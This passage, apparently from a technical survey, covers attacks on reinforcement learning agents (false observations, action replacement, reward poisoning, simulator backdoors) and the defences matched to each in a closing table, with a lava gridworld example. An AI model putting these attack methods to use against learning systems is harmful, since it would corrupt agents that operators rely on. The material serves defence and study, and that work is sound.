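The defender's problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty arises when the attacker can change what the victim sees. The victim then no longer knows which state it is in and has to choose actions that work for all the states it might be in. Even against a fixed attack, this is as hard as planning with hidden states, and McMahan and colleagues show that finding a nearly optimal defence is also NP-hard.

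Without false observations, the problem becomes tractable if the victim can see the whole state and the rewards take finitely many values. The victim works backwards from the last step. For an attacker who only replaces actions and wants to do as much harm as possible, the calculation is

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\;\min_{a'\in B(s,a)}\Big[r_h(s,a')+\mathbb E\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

where $B(s,a)$ lists the actions that the attacker can substitute for $a$, including $a$ itself. Suppose A is worth 1, B 0.8 and C 0.2, and the attacker can replace A with C but can't touch B. Choosing A then guarantees only 0.2, so the victim does better to choose B.

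McMahan and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with areas of lava. An undisturbed agent scored 3. The attacker could interfere only in two corners, but reduced the score to −100 with false observations and to −160 by replacing actions. The defended policy took a path between the two corners and still scored 3. This defence depended on knowing where the attacker could interfere, and no path would have been safe if the attacker could have interfered everywhere.

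Message authentication can make the defender's problem easier by ruling out some attacks. If the learner can trust its observations, this removes the part of the problem that makes it NP-hard. But the game doesn't cover sampling attacks during training, because the victim follows a fixed policy, so a false reward lowers its recorded score without changing what it does next.

The table matches each kind of tampering with the measure that addresses it most directly.

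| Attack | Measure | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards, states or actions on the link | Message authentication | The attacker controls neither machine and has no key |
| Replaying, reordering or swapping messages | Authenticated sequence numbers | Each reward names the action that earned it |
| Delaying or blocking messages | Time limits | The learner stops instead of skipping samples |
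| Reading traffic to learn the task | Encryption | The attacker has no key |
| False state readings after training | Bellman Deviation Detection by Rani and Franceschetti | Q-function from clean data, large enough drift |
| Small total amount of tampering | Corruption-tolerant learner of Chen and colleagues | Total well below $\sqrt T$, very small task |
| Extreme rewards in a few runs | Filter by Zhang and colleagues | Most runs are honest; tested with 1% altered |
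| Small changes to each reward | Larger lead for the best action, as in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* | The attacker's limit does not grow with the rewards |
| Cheapest change that forces a target policy | Working backwards, as Banihashem and colleagues do | Known transitions and cost measure |
| Repeated attacks with a changing lead | Learned settings of Nika and colleagues | True score available after each round |
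| Replacing a trained agent's actions | Worst-case policy of McMahan and colleagues | Known list of possible attacks |
| Backdoor from the simulator's author | None of these measures | The operator needs a simulator they can trust |
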